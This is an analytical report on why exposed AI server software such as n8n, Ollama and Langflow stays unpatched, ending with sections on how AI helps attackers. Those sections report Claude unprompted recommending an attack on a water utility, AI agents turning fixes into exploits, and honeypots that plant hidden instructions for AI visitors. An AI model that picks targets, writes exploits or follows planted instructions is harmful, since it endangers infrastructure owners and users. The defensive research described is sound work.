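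The scanner may also have been unreliable. Between the second and third rounds, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, from 140 to 464, although the list of candidates grew by only 13%. Real growth is unlikely to explain that. The first two rounds together found at most 212 servers, and at least 151 of those were missing from both later rounds.

The 41.6% is therefore an upper estimate of the share of servers that their owners shut down in those three days. That rate of loss also can't continue for long across all servers, because fewer than 1% would be left after a month. Some servers probably stay online steadily while others come and go. Checking each missing server several times over the following week would help to separate the two groups.

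#### What turnover does to patching figures

Many measures of progress don't distinguish servers that were fixed from servers that went offline. Suppose a scan in June finds 100 vulnerable servers. By July, the owners of 10 have installed the fix, 40 servers have gone offline, and people have set up 30 new servers with the same vulnerable code. A second scan finds 80 vulnerable servers, 50 old and 30 new.

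| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in the number of vulnerable servers | 20% |
| Share of June's servers that no longer appear vulnerable | 50% |
| Share of June's servers still online that have the fix | 17% |
| Share of all June's servers that have the fix | 10% |

Someone could describe the same month as 50% or 10% progress. Only the last two rows measure patching, and calculating them requires following individual servers, which is difficult when a server can return at a different address. It is easy to confuse servers that disappeared with servers that were patched. Padilla's paper calls nine high-risk servers that disappeared "remediated or decommissioned" in its introduction, but later states that disappearance alone can't confirm a repair.

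New MCP servers can repeat old flaws because people copy existing code. Censys found that 43% of the services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of some 19,000 public code repositories for MCP servers contain exploitable flaws. Anyone who sets up a server from one of the flawed repositories puts the flaw online again, even if the previous server with it is gone.

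Version numbers are little help here. Almost half of the services had a unique set of tools, so many are probably custom programs with no advisory to check them against. The MCP protocol version doesn't show how old the software is either. Censys found that 89% of services used the March 2025 version, whereas Wiz found that nearly all used the original from 2024, probably because the scanners requested different versions. A server that supports several versions normally agrees to the one requested.

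Turnover can also make owners seem to patch more often than they do. If most OpenClaw installations are a few weeks old, most will run a recent release even if no owner ever updates. The share of outdated installations would rise as soon as fewer new users arrived.

Fewer servers remain, but they may be more dangerous on average. Between Padilla's last two rounds, 22% of the servers with the highest risk rating disappeared, compared with 43% of the others. The number of servers with that rating fell from 41 to 35, but their share rose from 9% to 12%. These numbers are small and come from an unreliable scanner.

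Being online for only a short time also gives limited protection. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, has recorded scanners looking for MCP servers. Cruz quotes researchers whose OpenClaw decoy received its first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to make the decoy use an older version of its protocol that predates a security fix.

Deleting a server does not cancel the keys stored on it. Someone who tried OpenClaw for a weekend and then stopped renting the server may still have to revoke OpenClaw's access to their mailbox through their mail provider.

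## Why patching lags: the cases compared

Owners leave AI software unpatched for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The table compares the best-documented flaws in the six products.

| Product and flaw | Was there a fix when the flaw became public? | Did the maker announce it as a security fix? | Login by default? | First known attack | Share still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
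| Ollama, Bleeding Llama | Yes, for 69 days | Not until disclosure | No | None on the Danish decoys | Unknown; 8% of open servers still had a 2024 flaw |
| n8n, Ni8mare | Yes, for 50 days | Not until disclosure | Yes | Attempts by February 2026 | About 46% two days after disclosure |
| Langflow, several flaws | Not always; one fix came 18 days late | Yes | No, until October 2026 | 20 hours after the advisory, at the fastest | "Hundreds" of about 7,000 hosts in summer 2026 |
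| LiteLLM, database flaw | Yes, for one day | Yes, but many alerts came four days later | Yes, a key | Five days after the advisory | Unknown |
| Ray, missing login | No, for two years | The maker disputed the flaw | No | By February 2024 | Every release before November 2025 |
| OpenClaw, early flaws | Yes | Yes | Since late January 2026 | Unknown | About a third in February 2026 |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the products, because the shares were measured at different points in each flaw's history. Shadowserver counted the n8n servers two days after the announcement, while SecurityScorecard counted OpenClaw panels that were mostly days or weeks old. Custom MCP servers are missing from the table because many have no advisory or version number to check.

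### Reasons for not updating

Some owners don't know that their server exists. Hinton reports that Censys uses the term "shadow AI" for cases where a developer sets up a tool in an afternoon and the organisation may not know it is running. A scan can't show how common this is, because a forgotten server responds in the same way as one whose owner knows about it but hasn't updated it. Insurers may be able to find out. In September 2026 the firm KYND launched a tool that looks from outside for AI software run by companies applying for cyber insurance. An applicant can declare only the software it knows about, so comparing its declaration with the tool's results would show what it had missed.

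Other owners know about the server but get no warning. Ollama and n8n each released a fix weeks before saying what it fixed, and LiteLLM's advisory took four days to appear in many automated alerts. The makers, or the alert systems, caused that part of the delay.

Updates can also break things. An n8n owner has to check that existing workflows still run, and a Ray owner who turns on the new login has to give every machine the token. Linux distributors reduce this problem by adding only the security fix to an old version. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) explains that an Ubuntu server can be fully patched against two critical flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, and still show version 8.3.6. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists 8.3.36 as the official fixed release, so comparing version numbers alone would count that server as vulnerable.

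Sometimes there is no fix to install. Ray's users waited two years for the software to add a login. The PHP flaws made public in October 2026 have no official fix for version 8.1 or older, so owners of those servers have to move to a newer version and risk breaking their websites.

Some servers no longer have an active owner. LeakIX found that about 1,000 open Ollama servers still had a flaw from 2024, which suggests that their owners had abandoned them, or at least never updated them. But abandonment can't explain the whole n8n backlog, because owners had installed or updated at least a third of the vulnerable servers since about March.

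An owner may also know about a flaw and decide to leave it. According to a headline linked in Hinton's article, half of security leaders knowingly leave critical flaws open. The figure comes from a survey by Chainguard, which sells software components it keeps free of known flaws and so benefits if companies seem unable to do this themselves. The survey counts leaders, not flaws, so someone who postponed one update on an isolated machine counts the same as someone who ignores hundreds. It also leaves out servers the leaders don't know about.

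The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes slow patching to a lack of capacity. It argues that AI has made flaws easier to find, while fixing them takes as much work as before, so the backlog grows even if nobody becomes less careful. AI can also help write fixes, but owners still have to test and install them. The 80 or more n8n flaws in nine months fit this explanation well.

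### What moved the owners of older software

Censys followed four older products from January 2024 to May 2026, long enough to see which servers never change. The products were Jenkins, Cleo's file-transfer software, Microsoft SharePoint Server (for storing and sharing company documents) and Progress Telerik Report Server (for producing business reports).

For all four products, the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. Versions of intermediate age declined much more. Telerik 7.x, from 2021, lost 52.9 points. Pogorelec writes that the oldest servers are probably abandoned. A steady share doesn't prove this, because it also depends on how many newer servers are added or removed. If half of a product's servers disappeared, a steady share would mean that half of the oldest had gone too. But the same pattern in four unrelated products makes abandonment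 the most likely explanation.

Upgrade rates varied widely among the other servers. Owners upgraded between 5% and 9% of exposed Jenkins servers each month, and that rate changed little when a flaw became public. Many of these owners probably update on a schedule.

Most Cleo owners did not upgrade until a critical flaw became public. Before late October 2024, a median of 1.9% of servers upgraded each month, counting only those that Censys saw again and not those that went offline. After the disclosure, the rate rose to 38.4%. A second fix and reports of attacks followed, and by January 2025, 63% had upgraded. The ransomware gang Clop later claimed responsibility for attacks on several organisations.

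Accounts differ on what persuaded owners to act. Pogorelec links the change to Clop's claims and the listing of two Cleo flaws in the KEV catalog. Hinton puts the jump to 38.4% earlier, after the first disclosure. If Hinton's order is right, many owners acted on an advisory alone, which is a reason for makers to announce their fixes.

### From monthly rates to half-lives

Half-lives make these rates easier to compare. If a share *u* of the remaining servers upgrades each month, then (1 − *u*)ⁿ of the original group is still on an old version after *n* months. Setting this to one half and solving for *n* gives the half-life in months:

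*n* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *u*)

| Servers | Upgraded each month | Half-life | Left after a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo, before the disclosure | 1.9% | 36 months | 79% |
| Jenkins | 5% to 9% | 14 to 7 months | 54% to 32% |
| Cleo, after the disclosure | 38.4% | 1.4 months | 0.3% |

The 0.3% is far too optimistic because the formula assumes that every remaining server is equally likely to get an upgrade next month. Attentive owners upgrade first, so a growing share of the remaining servers belongs to people who will never upgrade.

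Suppose that 20 of 100 servers are abandoned and that the owners of the other 80 upgrade at 48% a month. In the first month, 38 servers are upgraded, the same share as for Cleo. The total upgraded passes 63 during the third month, which also matches Cleo's record. After a year, the 20 abandoned servers are still unpatched, whereas the formula gives fewer than one.

Cleo's early figures fit a constant rate as well as they fit this example, so they can't be used to estimate how many servers will never change. That requires measuring after the publicity ends, as Censys does with its PHP tracker. The tracker follows services Censys has seen on a vulnerable version and records when a scan first finds them fixed. A similar tracker for n8n would show whether the same servers were vulnerable in January and July.

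The group that never upgrades is sometimes small. SANS Internet Storm Center (2025) reviewed Shodan data on exploited flaws and concluded that owners still patch "not nearly quickly enough". But it mentions one exception, a 2019 flaw in Citrix networking equipment, which was patched fairly quickly and remained in very few systems.

### Is AI software worse than other software?

Owners of AI software seem to patch about as badly as other server owners, although they often have more to patch. In a 2026 news report listed in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*, over 800 of nearly 10,000 exposed SharePoint servers, or about 8%, lacked fixes for two recent flaws. The 76% for n8n is far higher, but it covers any of several critical flaws. For Ni8mare alone, Shadowserver still counted 24,607 vulnerable n8n servers in early February, about 11% of its January total. The comparison is rough because the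 SharePoint and n8n flaws may have been public for different lengths of time.

n8n's owners also reacted quickly to publicity. The number of servers open to Ni8mare fell by 77% in about four weeks. If patching explained the whole fall, the half-life would be about two weeks, a third of Cleo's after its disclosure. Patching probably explains only part of it, so owners were slower than this suggests.

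When critical flaws are found often, an owner who updates at an ordinary pace can look careless. If an owner updates every three months and the maker releases one critical fix a year, the server will lack that fix for six weeks on average, or about 12% of the time. With a critical fix every month, the same server will be vulnerable about 83% of the time. Part of n8n's 76% may therefore reflect how often critical flaws were found.

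Companies are also getting slower at patching software in general. The median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year, according to Tenable's summary of Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches. Tenable, which sells tools for finding flaws, also reports from the study that the share of flaws organisations fixed completely fell below the previous year's 38%, and that 31% of the breaches began with an exploited flaw.

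Few organisations patch quickly enough to prevent the fastest attacks. *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours* (Alger, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 900 security practitioners and leaders. Most of the other 91% would have patched Langflow's March flaw after the first attack on it. The true share may be below 9%, since people tend to overstate how well their own organisation does.

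Black Kite, which rates the security of companies' suppliers, found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026). These companies sell AI, but the flaw may be in an ordinary mail server rather than in AI software. Because Black Kite checks servers from outside, it can mistake one with a back-ported fix for a vulnerable one. Large companies are more likely to fail the test, since one vulnerable server among 500 is enough. Black Kite would need to report results from the same test in other industries to show that AI companies are worse.

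### Safer defaults

Requiring a login by default has the best evidence of any remedy. In the test by Hou and colleagues, most Ollama services responded to requests without a login, while Open WebUI services almost never did. Many people run both programs, so differences in user caution are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A login would have stopped only some of the attacks in the first table. It would have blocked the ShadowRay campaigns and most of the strangers who use open Ollama servers, including anyone trying to exploit Bleeding Llama without a password. Owners of n8n, Langflow and LiteLLM servers needed the patch even if they had a login, because Ni8mare worked through n8n's public forms, Langflow's March flaw was in workflows that owners share with the public, and LiteLLM's flaw was in the key check itself.

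New defaults also spread slowly among old servers. VPN Central's *Nearly 6 million internet-facing FTP servers remain exposed in 2026, Censys warns* (2026) reports that default settings still account for much of the exposure of FTP, a file-transfer system from the 1970s. Safer defaults can spread more quickly in AI software because it is growing faster. If the number of exposed servers doubles in 13 months, at least half of those online at the end will be new, and a safer default can protect them even if no existing owner updates.

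### Automatic updates

Automatic updates can reach owners who never read advisories, and even servers that people have forgotten. The timelines in the earlier cases allow a rough test. If every server had installed each release three days after it came out:

- n8n servers would have had the Ni8mare fix 47 days before the announcement.
- Ollama servers would have had the Bleeding Llama fix 66 days before disclosure.
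- LiteLLM servers would have had the database fix more than three days before the first known attack.

Patching within three days would not have helped Ray's users, because there was no fix. It would also have been too slow for Langflow's March flaw unless the fix had come out well before the advisory.

The three-day wait would also have avoided LiteLLM's poisoned releases. But the test assumes that automatic updates work and that owners leave them on. An owner whose workflows break after an automatic update may turn the feature off and miss later fixes. Makers can reduce this risk by offering security fixes for older versions, as n8n does for version 1. The evidence for automatic updates is weaker than the evidence for logins because it comes from reconstructed timelines, not from comparing servers with and without the feature.

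### Notices to owners

Researchers often test warnings by sending them to some owners and comparing the results with owners who weren't warned. Warnings generally raise the share of systems that owners fix, but many systems stay vulnerable.

A warning also has to reach the right person. Registration records show which company an internet address belongs to, and that company is often the internet provider rather than the equipment's owner. Censys describes this problem for industrial systems, about 70% of which are on consumer and mobile networks. A researcher may be able to contact only the mobile carrier, which has no authority over the equipment.

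Ollama servers at home pose the same difficulty. Warnings should work better for rented cloud machines, because the cloud company can contact its customers, and for n8n servers whose domain name shows which business runs them.

Unlike researchers, insurers already know whom to contact, and they can raise premiums or refuse cover. Hinton describes how outside scans could help insurers, but gives no evidence that insured companies patch faster.

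### Deadlines for US agencies

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued new patching rules for federal agencies, known as Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) lists four things that determine how urgent a flaw is:

- whether the system is publicly exposed
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attacker gains

US agencies have three days to deal with a listed flaw if attackers can exploit it automatically to take full control of an exposed system. They must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that agencies can fix the software, disable it or take it off the internet. They have two weeks for many other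 flaws and up to two months for the least serious.

Agencies must follow the new timetable from 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting short deadlines for individual flaws. It allowed three days for LiteLLM's database flaw in May and for a Ray flaw in August. For the PHP flaws, the deadline was 29 October, eight days after the fix (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). Attacks had started four days before the fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), so an agency that patched on the deadline could have been open to attack for 12 days.

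The AI products have the same problem, because the time allowed for patching starts only when CISA lists a flaw. A deadline three days after the listing would have fallen 15 days after the first known attack on LiteLLM's database flaw and 10 days after the first known attack on Langflow's March flaw. Wiley Rein adds that the guidance doesn't address attacks before a listing or flaws without a patch. Ray's missing login once had no patch.

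Three days is also much faster than anything in Censys's study of older products. If a constant share of the remaining unpatched servers were fixed each hour, half of all servers would need the fix within 17 hours for 95% to meet the deadline. Owners of servers running Cleo took about six weeks to patch half of them, even after a critical disclosure. Agencies may do better if they manage their servers centrally, but Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The previous KEV rule, from 2021, required agencies to report their progress but had no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

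The directive sets no deadline for most owners of exposed AI software, such as a private company with an n8n server or a hobbyist with an OpenClaw panel. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) covers federal civilian agencies but excludes national security systems and some systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It doesn't bind contractors directly, although agencies have to review their contracts. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is extending similar rules to those services from 7 December. Providers have a grace period until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP (2026) says it will revoke the certification of any that don't comply.

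### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the makers of software instead of the people who run it. Under the text adopted in 2024, its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also inform affected users. These duties extend to products already on the market.

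The reporting duty would probably not have shortened the silence over Bleeding Llama or Ni8mare, because it applies only once the maker knows of an attack. A separate duty fits those cases better. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to publish information about a flaw once they have released the fix. They may delay publication to give users time to update if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. n8n gave essentially this reason for its 50 days of silence, so the Act might have allowed the delay.

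Other duties that apply from December 2027 address several reasons for late patching. Makers must ship products with secure default settings and, where suitable, automatic security updates that users can still turn off. Where technically feasible, they must also separate security fixes from new features, so that an n8n owner could install an urgent fix without testing a new version of the whole product.

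The Act exempts free software that nobody supplies as part of a business, which probably includes many hobbyists' MCP servers. It places lighter duties on "stewards", organisations that support free software for commercial use but don't sell it. n8n would find it hard to claim either status because it sells its software. OpenClaw's position is less clear.

Products on the market before December 2027 are exempt from most of the later duties unless the maker substantially modifies them. The Act also doesn't require the owner of an old server to update it or switch it off.

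## What AI changes for attackers

Three days is a tight deadline for an agency to install a fix, but an attacker with a working exploit may need only minutes. AI could help attackers find targets, turn a published fix into an exploit, attack many servers at once and work inside a server after breaking in, though it helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

### Where AI saves attackers time

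Attackers could already find targets quickly without AI. A scanner running at Censys's rate of 26.5 million probes a second can try one port on every IPv4 address in under three minutes. A language model is more useful for sorting the results. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude in early 2026 to search broadly for possible targets in Mexico. Without being asked, Claude picked out the control system of a water utility in Monterrey and recommended attacking it. The attacker had no background in industrial systems, and the attack failed.

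Writing an exploit has traditionally taken the most skill. The attacker has to work out what a fix changed, why the old code was unsafe and how to exploit it. In one earlier project, experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws in Linux, or about ten hours each.

Once an exploit exists, an ordinary script can try it on thousands of servers, as someone apparently did with Langflow's March flaw. AI adds little if the servers are all alike, but it helps more when their settings differ, because an agent can adjust its approach where a fixed script would fail.

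The work an attacker does inside a server also varies from one victim to the next, and it used to take up the attacker's own time. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who, after breaking into an organisation's cloud systems, built a group of AI agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems. A Langflow or LiteLLM server would be a good starting point for such an operation because it stores keys.

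### Three experiments on writing exploits

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI turns public information about a flaw into an exploit. It tested a system called CVE-GENIE on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025. For each flaw, the system's agents had to rebuild the vulnerable software and produce an exploit that passed an automatic check. They succeeded with 428, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. Some advisories already included an exploit, so in those cases the agents only had to make a known attack work.

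The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, is a harder target. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the fixes for 100 kernel flaws already shown to be exploitable. With the stronger of two OpenAI models, the agent triggered 56 of the flaws, at an average of $4.02 and 19 minutes per attempt. With the weaker model, it triggered 47. Repeated runs with the stronger model raised the total to 64. Triggering a flaw meant crashing the kernel, which is usually only the first part of an attack. The agent ran its tests on the target machine itself, so these flaws would mainly help an intruder who already had access to it.

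*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) is the most demanding test. Agents received the old and new compiled versions of a program, without the source code or any description of the flaw. The 100 flaws came from 53 widely used projects. An agent first had to find an input that triggered the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. For a full exploit, it had to steal a secret from a running copy of the old version. The researchers checked the agents' logs by hand and rejected secrets obtained by cheating.

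| Agent and model | Triggered the flaw | Full exploit | Average cost per flaw | Average time per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28.11 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $14.90 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38.34 | 5.8 hours |

Each full exploit from Codex cost about $140 and took about 11 hours of running time, including failed attempts. An attacker could finish much sooner by running the attempts in parallel.

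Access to the fix helped the agents. On 20 of the flaws, Codex produced two full exploits when it had only the old version and five when it had the fixed version as well. A written description of the flaw did not help. On 50 flaws, Codex produced 12 full exploits without a description and 10 with one. The differences are small, but they suggest that a software maker gains little by publishing a vague advisory once the fix is available.

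These results could overstate the danger. Codex had exploited 20 programs, but it succeeded with only two of them after Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt them with standard protections against memory errors. Chance and technical failures explain part of that drop. The researchers also ran the main tests with the models' safeguards turned off, so an ordinary customer would probably get more refusals.

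For the products in this report, however, the 20% is probably too low. The makers of n8n, Langflow and LiteLLM publish their source code, so attackers can read code changes directly. Many of the flaws in these products are missing checks or mishandled text, which tend to be easier to exploit than memory errors. The flaws CVE-GENIE covers are more like these, and one of its detailed examples is a missing permission check in Lunary, a tool for monitoring AI applications. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since these experiments.

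#### Fixes that nobody has announced

AI agents can analyze software updates cheaply, which makes it riskier to release a security fix without announcing it, as n8n did with Ni8mare and Ollama did with Bleeding Llama. A person would struggle to check every n8n release for hidden security fixes. In July, the median exposed n8n server was missing 103 releases, and an agent could examine them all for about $2,900 at CyberBinGym's average cost for Codex. The agent would miss some fixes and raise false alarms, but an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. A software maker that waits weeks to disclose a flaw may therefore give attackers a head start over owners who update only when they hear of one.

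#### Models without a provider

Companies that run AI models can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they coordinated AI tools rather than by their technical skill.

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately has no account that a company can suspend. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that such models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, safeguards at the leading companies delay the spread of a new hacking ability by about six months. Many servers can be fixed in that time, but the owners of the oldest ones have already gone longer than that without installing fixes.

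### AI-enabled intrusions so far

The clearest example of attackers using AI to turn fixes into attacks comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found a system called exploit_agent on a server an attacker had left open to the internet. The system compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a fix, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. It used several AI models, some from leading companies and some running locally. Notes on the server were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

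*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) uses a stronger description than the evidence clearly supports. The server held data stolen from victims, but some or all of it may have come from ordinary tools, also on the server, for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. One of the notes called the system a "pilot", so it may still have been a trial. Google sells security services and benefits when companies worry about such attacks, but the exposed files are much better evidence than a guess based on an attacker's speed.

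Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that another attacker's AI agent had exposed its own files by mistake when it started a file server in its home directory. The logs showed the agent, which used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, listing flaws, downloading public exploits and trying them on targets. According to Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, the automatic attacks stalled when they reached systems that required a login. The attacker, who was in Zhuhai, China, then continued by hand, using the information the agent had gathered, and stole data.

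AI has also helped attackers find a flaw that had no fix. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had developed an exploit for a web-based administration tool. Google had high confidence that AI was involved, partly because the code contained an invented severity score (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The criminals planned to attack many servers, but their mistakes probably hindered them.

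The table shows whether these cases, and one caught by a decoy from the security company Darktrace, involved unpatched AI software.

| Case | What AI did | What the attacker targeted | Unpatched AI software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Wrote exploits from fixes and ran them | Popular web applications | None named |
| Zhuhai attacker | Listed flaws and tried public exploits | Network equipment, web servers and Marimo, a data-science tool | Marimo at most, and the attacker worked by hand |
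| Credential theft in the cloud | Collected passwords and keys after the break-in | An organisation's cloud systems | None named |
| Administration tool | Helped find a flaw and write the exploit | A tool for managing servers | No, and no fix existed |
| Monterrey | Picked the target | A water utility's controls | No |
| Darktrace's decoy | Wrote the malware | React2Shell, a flaw in website software | No |

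None of these cases involves any of the six products examined earlier. The closest case is the attack on LiteLLM's database flaw, in which Sysdig thought a language model might have helped the attacker. Attackers exploit unpatched AI software, and some intruders use AI, but there is little public evidence of attackers using AI to exploit that software.

This may be because ordinary scripts were enough to exploit flaws as simple as Ray's missing login. It may also be because victims rarely learn how an attacker worked. Investigators could see how two of these operations worked only because the attackers had left their own servers open.

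### Thousands of exposed attack tools

Attackers no longer have to build their own AI hacking system, because several free programs, including ARTEX, use AI agents to look for weaknesses and exploit them. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had described the program's use in real intrusions two weeks earlier.

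Many people who install such programs leave them open to the internet, just as owners of AI software do. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed copies of 15 such programs on 23 November. ARTEX accounted for about 70% of the total on most days. The total had risen from just under 3,700 a day earlier, mostly because the count for PentestCode tripled. One operator starting many copies could cause such a jump, so it is weak evidence of how many people use these tools.

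Other counts of ARTEX alone differ widely. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported just over 1,400 on 9 November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported 8,427 addresses in December, 90% of which first appeared after the program disappeared from GitHub. Shadowserver's 70% figure implies that only about 2,600 copies were online on a typical day in late November, so the December figure is probably cumulative. Even so, removing ARTEX from GitHub did not stop people from installing it.

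Not every copy belongs to a criminal, because security teams use the same programs to test their own networks. TechRadar reports that at least a tenth of the copies in its count ran alongside other malicious tools, although a professional tester may have such tools too. The counts also leave out copies hidden behind a login, and skilled attackers are probably more likely to hide theirs that way.

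### Decoys that detect AI attackers

The first attempt to count AI attackers found hardly any. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a trial by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities. For about three months, decoys at ten internet addresses offered a remote login service with known weaknesses. The decoys displayed text with hidden instructions that an ordinary script would ignore but an AI agent might follow. A visitor that followed them and typically replied within about 1.7 seconds was probably an AI agent.

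The decoys recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible AI agents. That is about one possible agent per million attempts, but one attacker with a simple script can make thousands of attempts, so the share of attackers who used AI may have been higher. Some of the eight may have been people. One visitor, for example, followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands.

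The method would probably miss many agents today. Newer models are better at ignoring hidden instructions, and models that reason at length may take more than 1.7 seconds to reply. The decoys also imitated only one kind of service, so they could not detect an AI agent attacking n8n or Langflow through a web page.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy that can identify an agent's AI model from how it writes. The decoy offers something valuable, such as a set of passwords, but first asks for a written explanation. It doesn't depend on fooling the agent with hidden instructions. In controlled tests, the system identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. It also identified which of four programs was running the model in 92% of tests. The writing still helped identify agents when the researchers told them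 to give a false name.

These tests show how to identify an AI attacker but do not count real ones. Shadowserver's decoys come closer to a count. Between 9 and 23 November, they recorded activity from more than 80 addresses running known AI attack programs, equal to about 2% of the number of such addresses exposed on 23 November. Many of the others may belong to testers, but their owners may also have attacked other targets or used different addresses. AI attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent recognised 97% of decoys when given hints about what to look for, and 19% without them.

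### Who loses when attacks come sooner

A hypothetical example shows who is harmed when attackers move faster. Suppose 100,000 hosts are vulnerable when the maker announces a flaw and releases a fix. Attackers strike once and compromise every host that still lacks the fix. Owners patch a constant fraction of the remaining hosts each day, so the half-life from the previous section determines how many are still unpatched when the attack comes.

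| Half-life of patching | Hosts open after 5 days | Hosts open after 5 hours | Extra victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 92,300 | 99,700 | 7,400 |
| 2 days | 17,700 | 93,000 | About 75,000 |

After the disclosure of a critical vulnerability in Cleo's software, unpatched systems had a half-life of about 43 days. At that rate, an attacker who takes five days to write an exploit loses less than 8% of the possible victims, so writing it in five hours makes little difference. With a half-life of two days, an attacker who writes the exploit in five hours instead of five days reaches more than five times as many victims.

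Owners patch at different speeds. Suppose that 30,000 of the hosts have a half-life of 2 days, 50,000 have a half-life of 43 days, and the other 20,000 are never patched. Attackers who strike after five days find 71,400 open hosts, while those who strike after five hours find 97,700. Of the 26,300 extra victims, 86% belong to the owners who patch promptly.

Faster attacks therefore mainly take away the benefit of patching quickly, because the majority, who patch slowly, would have been exposed either way. Counting hosts may understate this loss, since organisations that patch within days often do so because their servers hold something valuable.

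Fewer servers would be compromised than the assumptions imply, because some would have protection in front of them and attackers rarely reach every host at once. Patching is also uneven in the first few hours, since a fix released at night may wait until somebody arrives at work. The main comparison still holds, because a delay of a few days makes little difference to a server that stays unpatched for months.

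### What more attacks and more exploits would add

AI could harm slow patchers more by increasing the number of attacks. Suppose that, instead of striking once, they start at time *t* and each day break into a share *a* of the hosts that are still open. If owners patch at a daily rate *p*, which is ln 2 divided by the half-life *h*, the share of all hosts that attackers eventually reach is:

2^(−*t*/*h*) × *a* / (*a* + *p*)

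The first part is the share of hosts still open when the attacks begin. The second is the share of those that attackers reach before the owner installs the fix. For 100,000 hosts, this gives:

| Half-life of patching | Share attacked each day | Victims if attacks start after 5 days | Victims if attacks start after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 1% | 35,300 | 38,200 |
| 43 days | 10% | 79,400 | 85,800 |
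| 2 days | 1% | 500 | 2,600 |
| 2 days | 10% | 4,000 | 20,800 |

Among slow patchers, the number of victims rises by 8% if attackers start earlier and more than doubles if they launch ten times as many attacks. In this model, attackers eventually compromise any server that nobody patches, and more attacks only make this happen sooner.

More working exploits would also hurt slow patchers most, because an old server lacks many fixes at once. If attackers have working exploits for 1% of all flaws, the chance that they can use at least one against a server with 20 known flaws is 18%. If they have exploits for 10% of flaws, the chance rises to 88%. For a server that lacks only one fix, it rises from 1% to 10%. The calculation treats the flaws as independent, whereas attackers prefer the easy ones.

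Rapid7's figures for 2025 suggest that attackers ignore most serious flaws. At CVE-GENIE's average cost, trying to reproduce all of that year's roughly 18,100 serious flaws would cost about $50,000. Many attempts would fail because the system needs source code, and a flaw reproduced in a lab is not always practical to exploit in a real attack. But cost alone no longer explains why attackers leave so many flaws unused.

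There are some signs that attackers are exploiting more flaws. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) counts 215 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, up 34% from a year earlier. Markovic reports that Google counted 22 flaws exploited in August 2026 before a fix existed, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. August may have been an unusual month, and better detection or more published flaws could explain part of both increases. Recorded Future concludes that most attackers used AI to support familiar methods.

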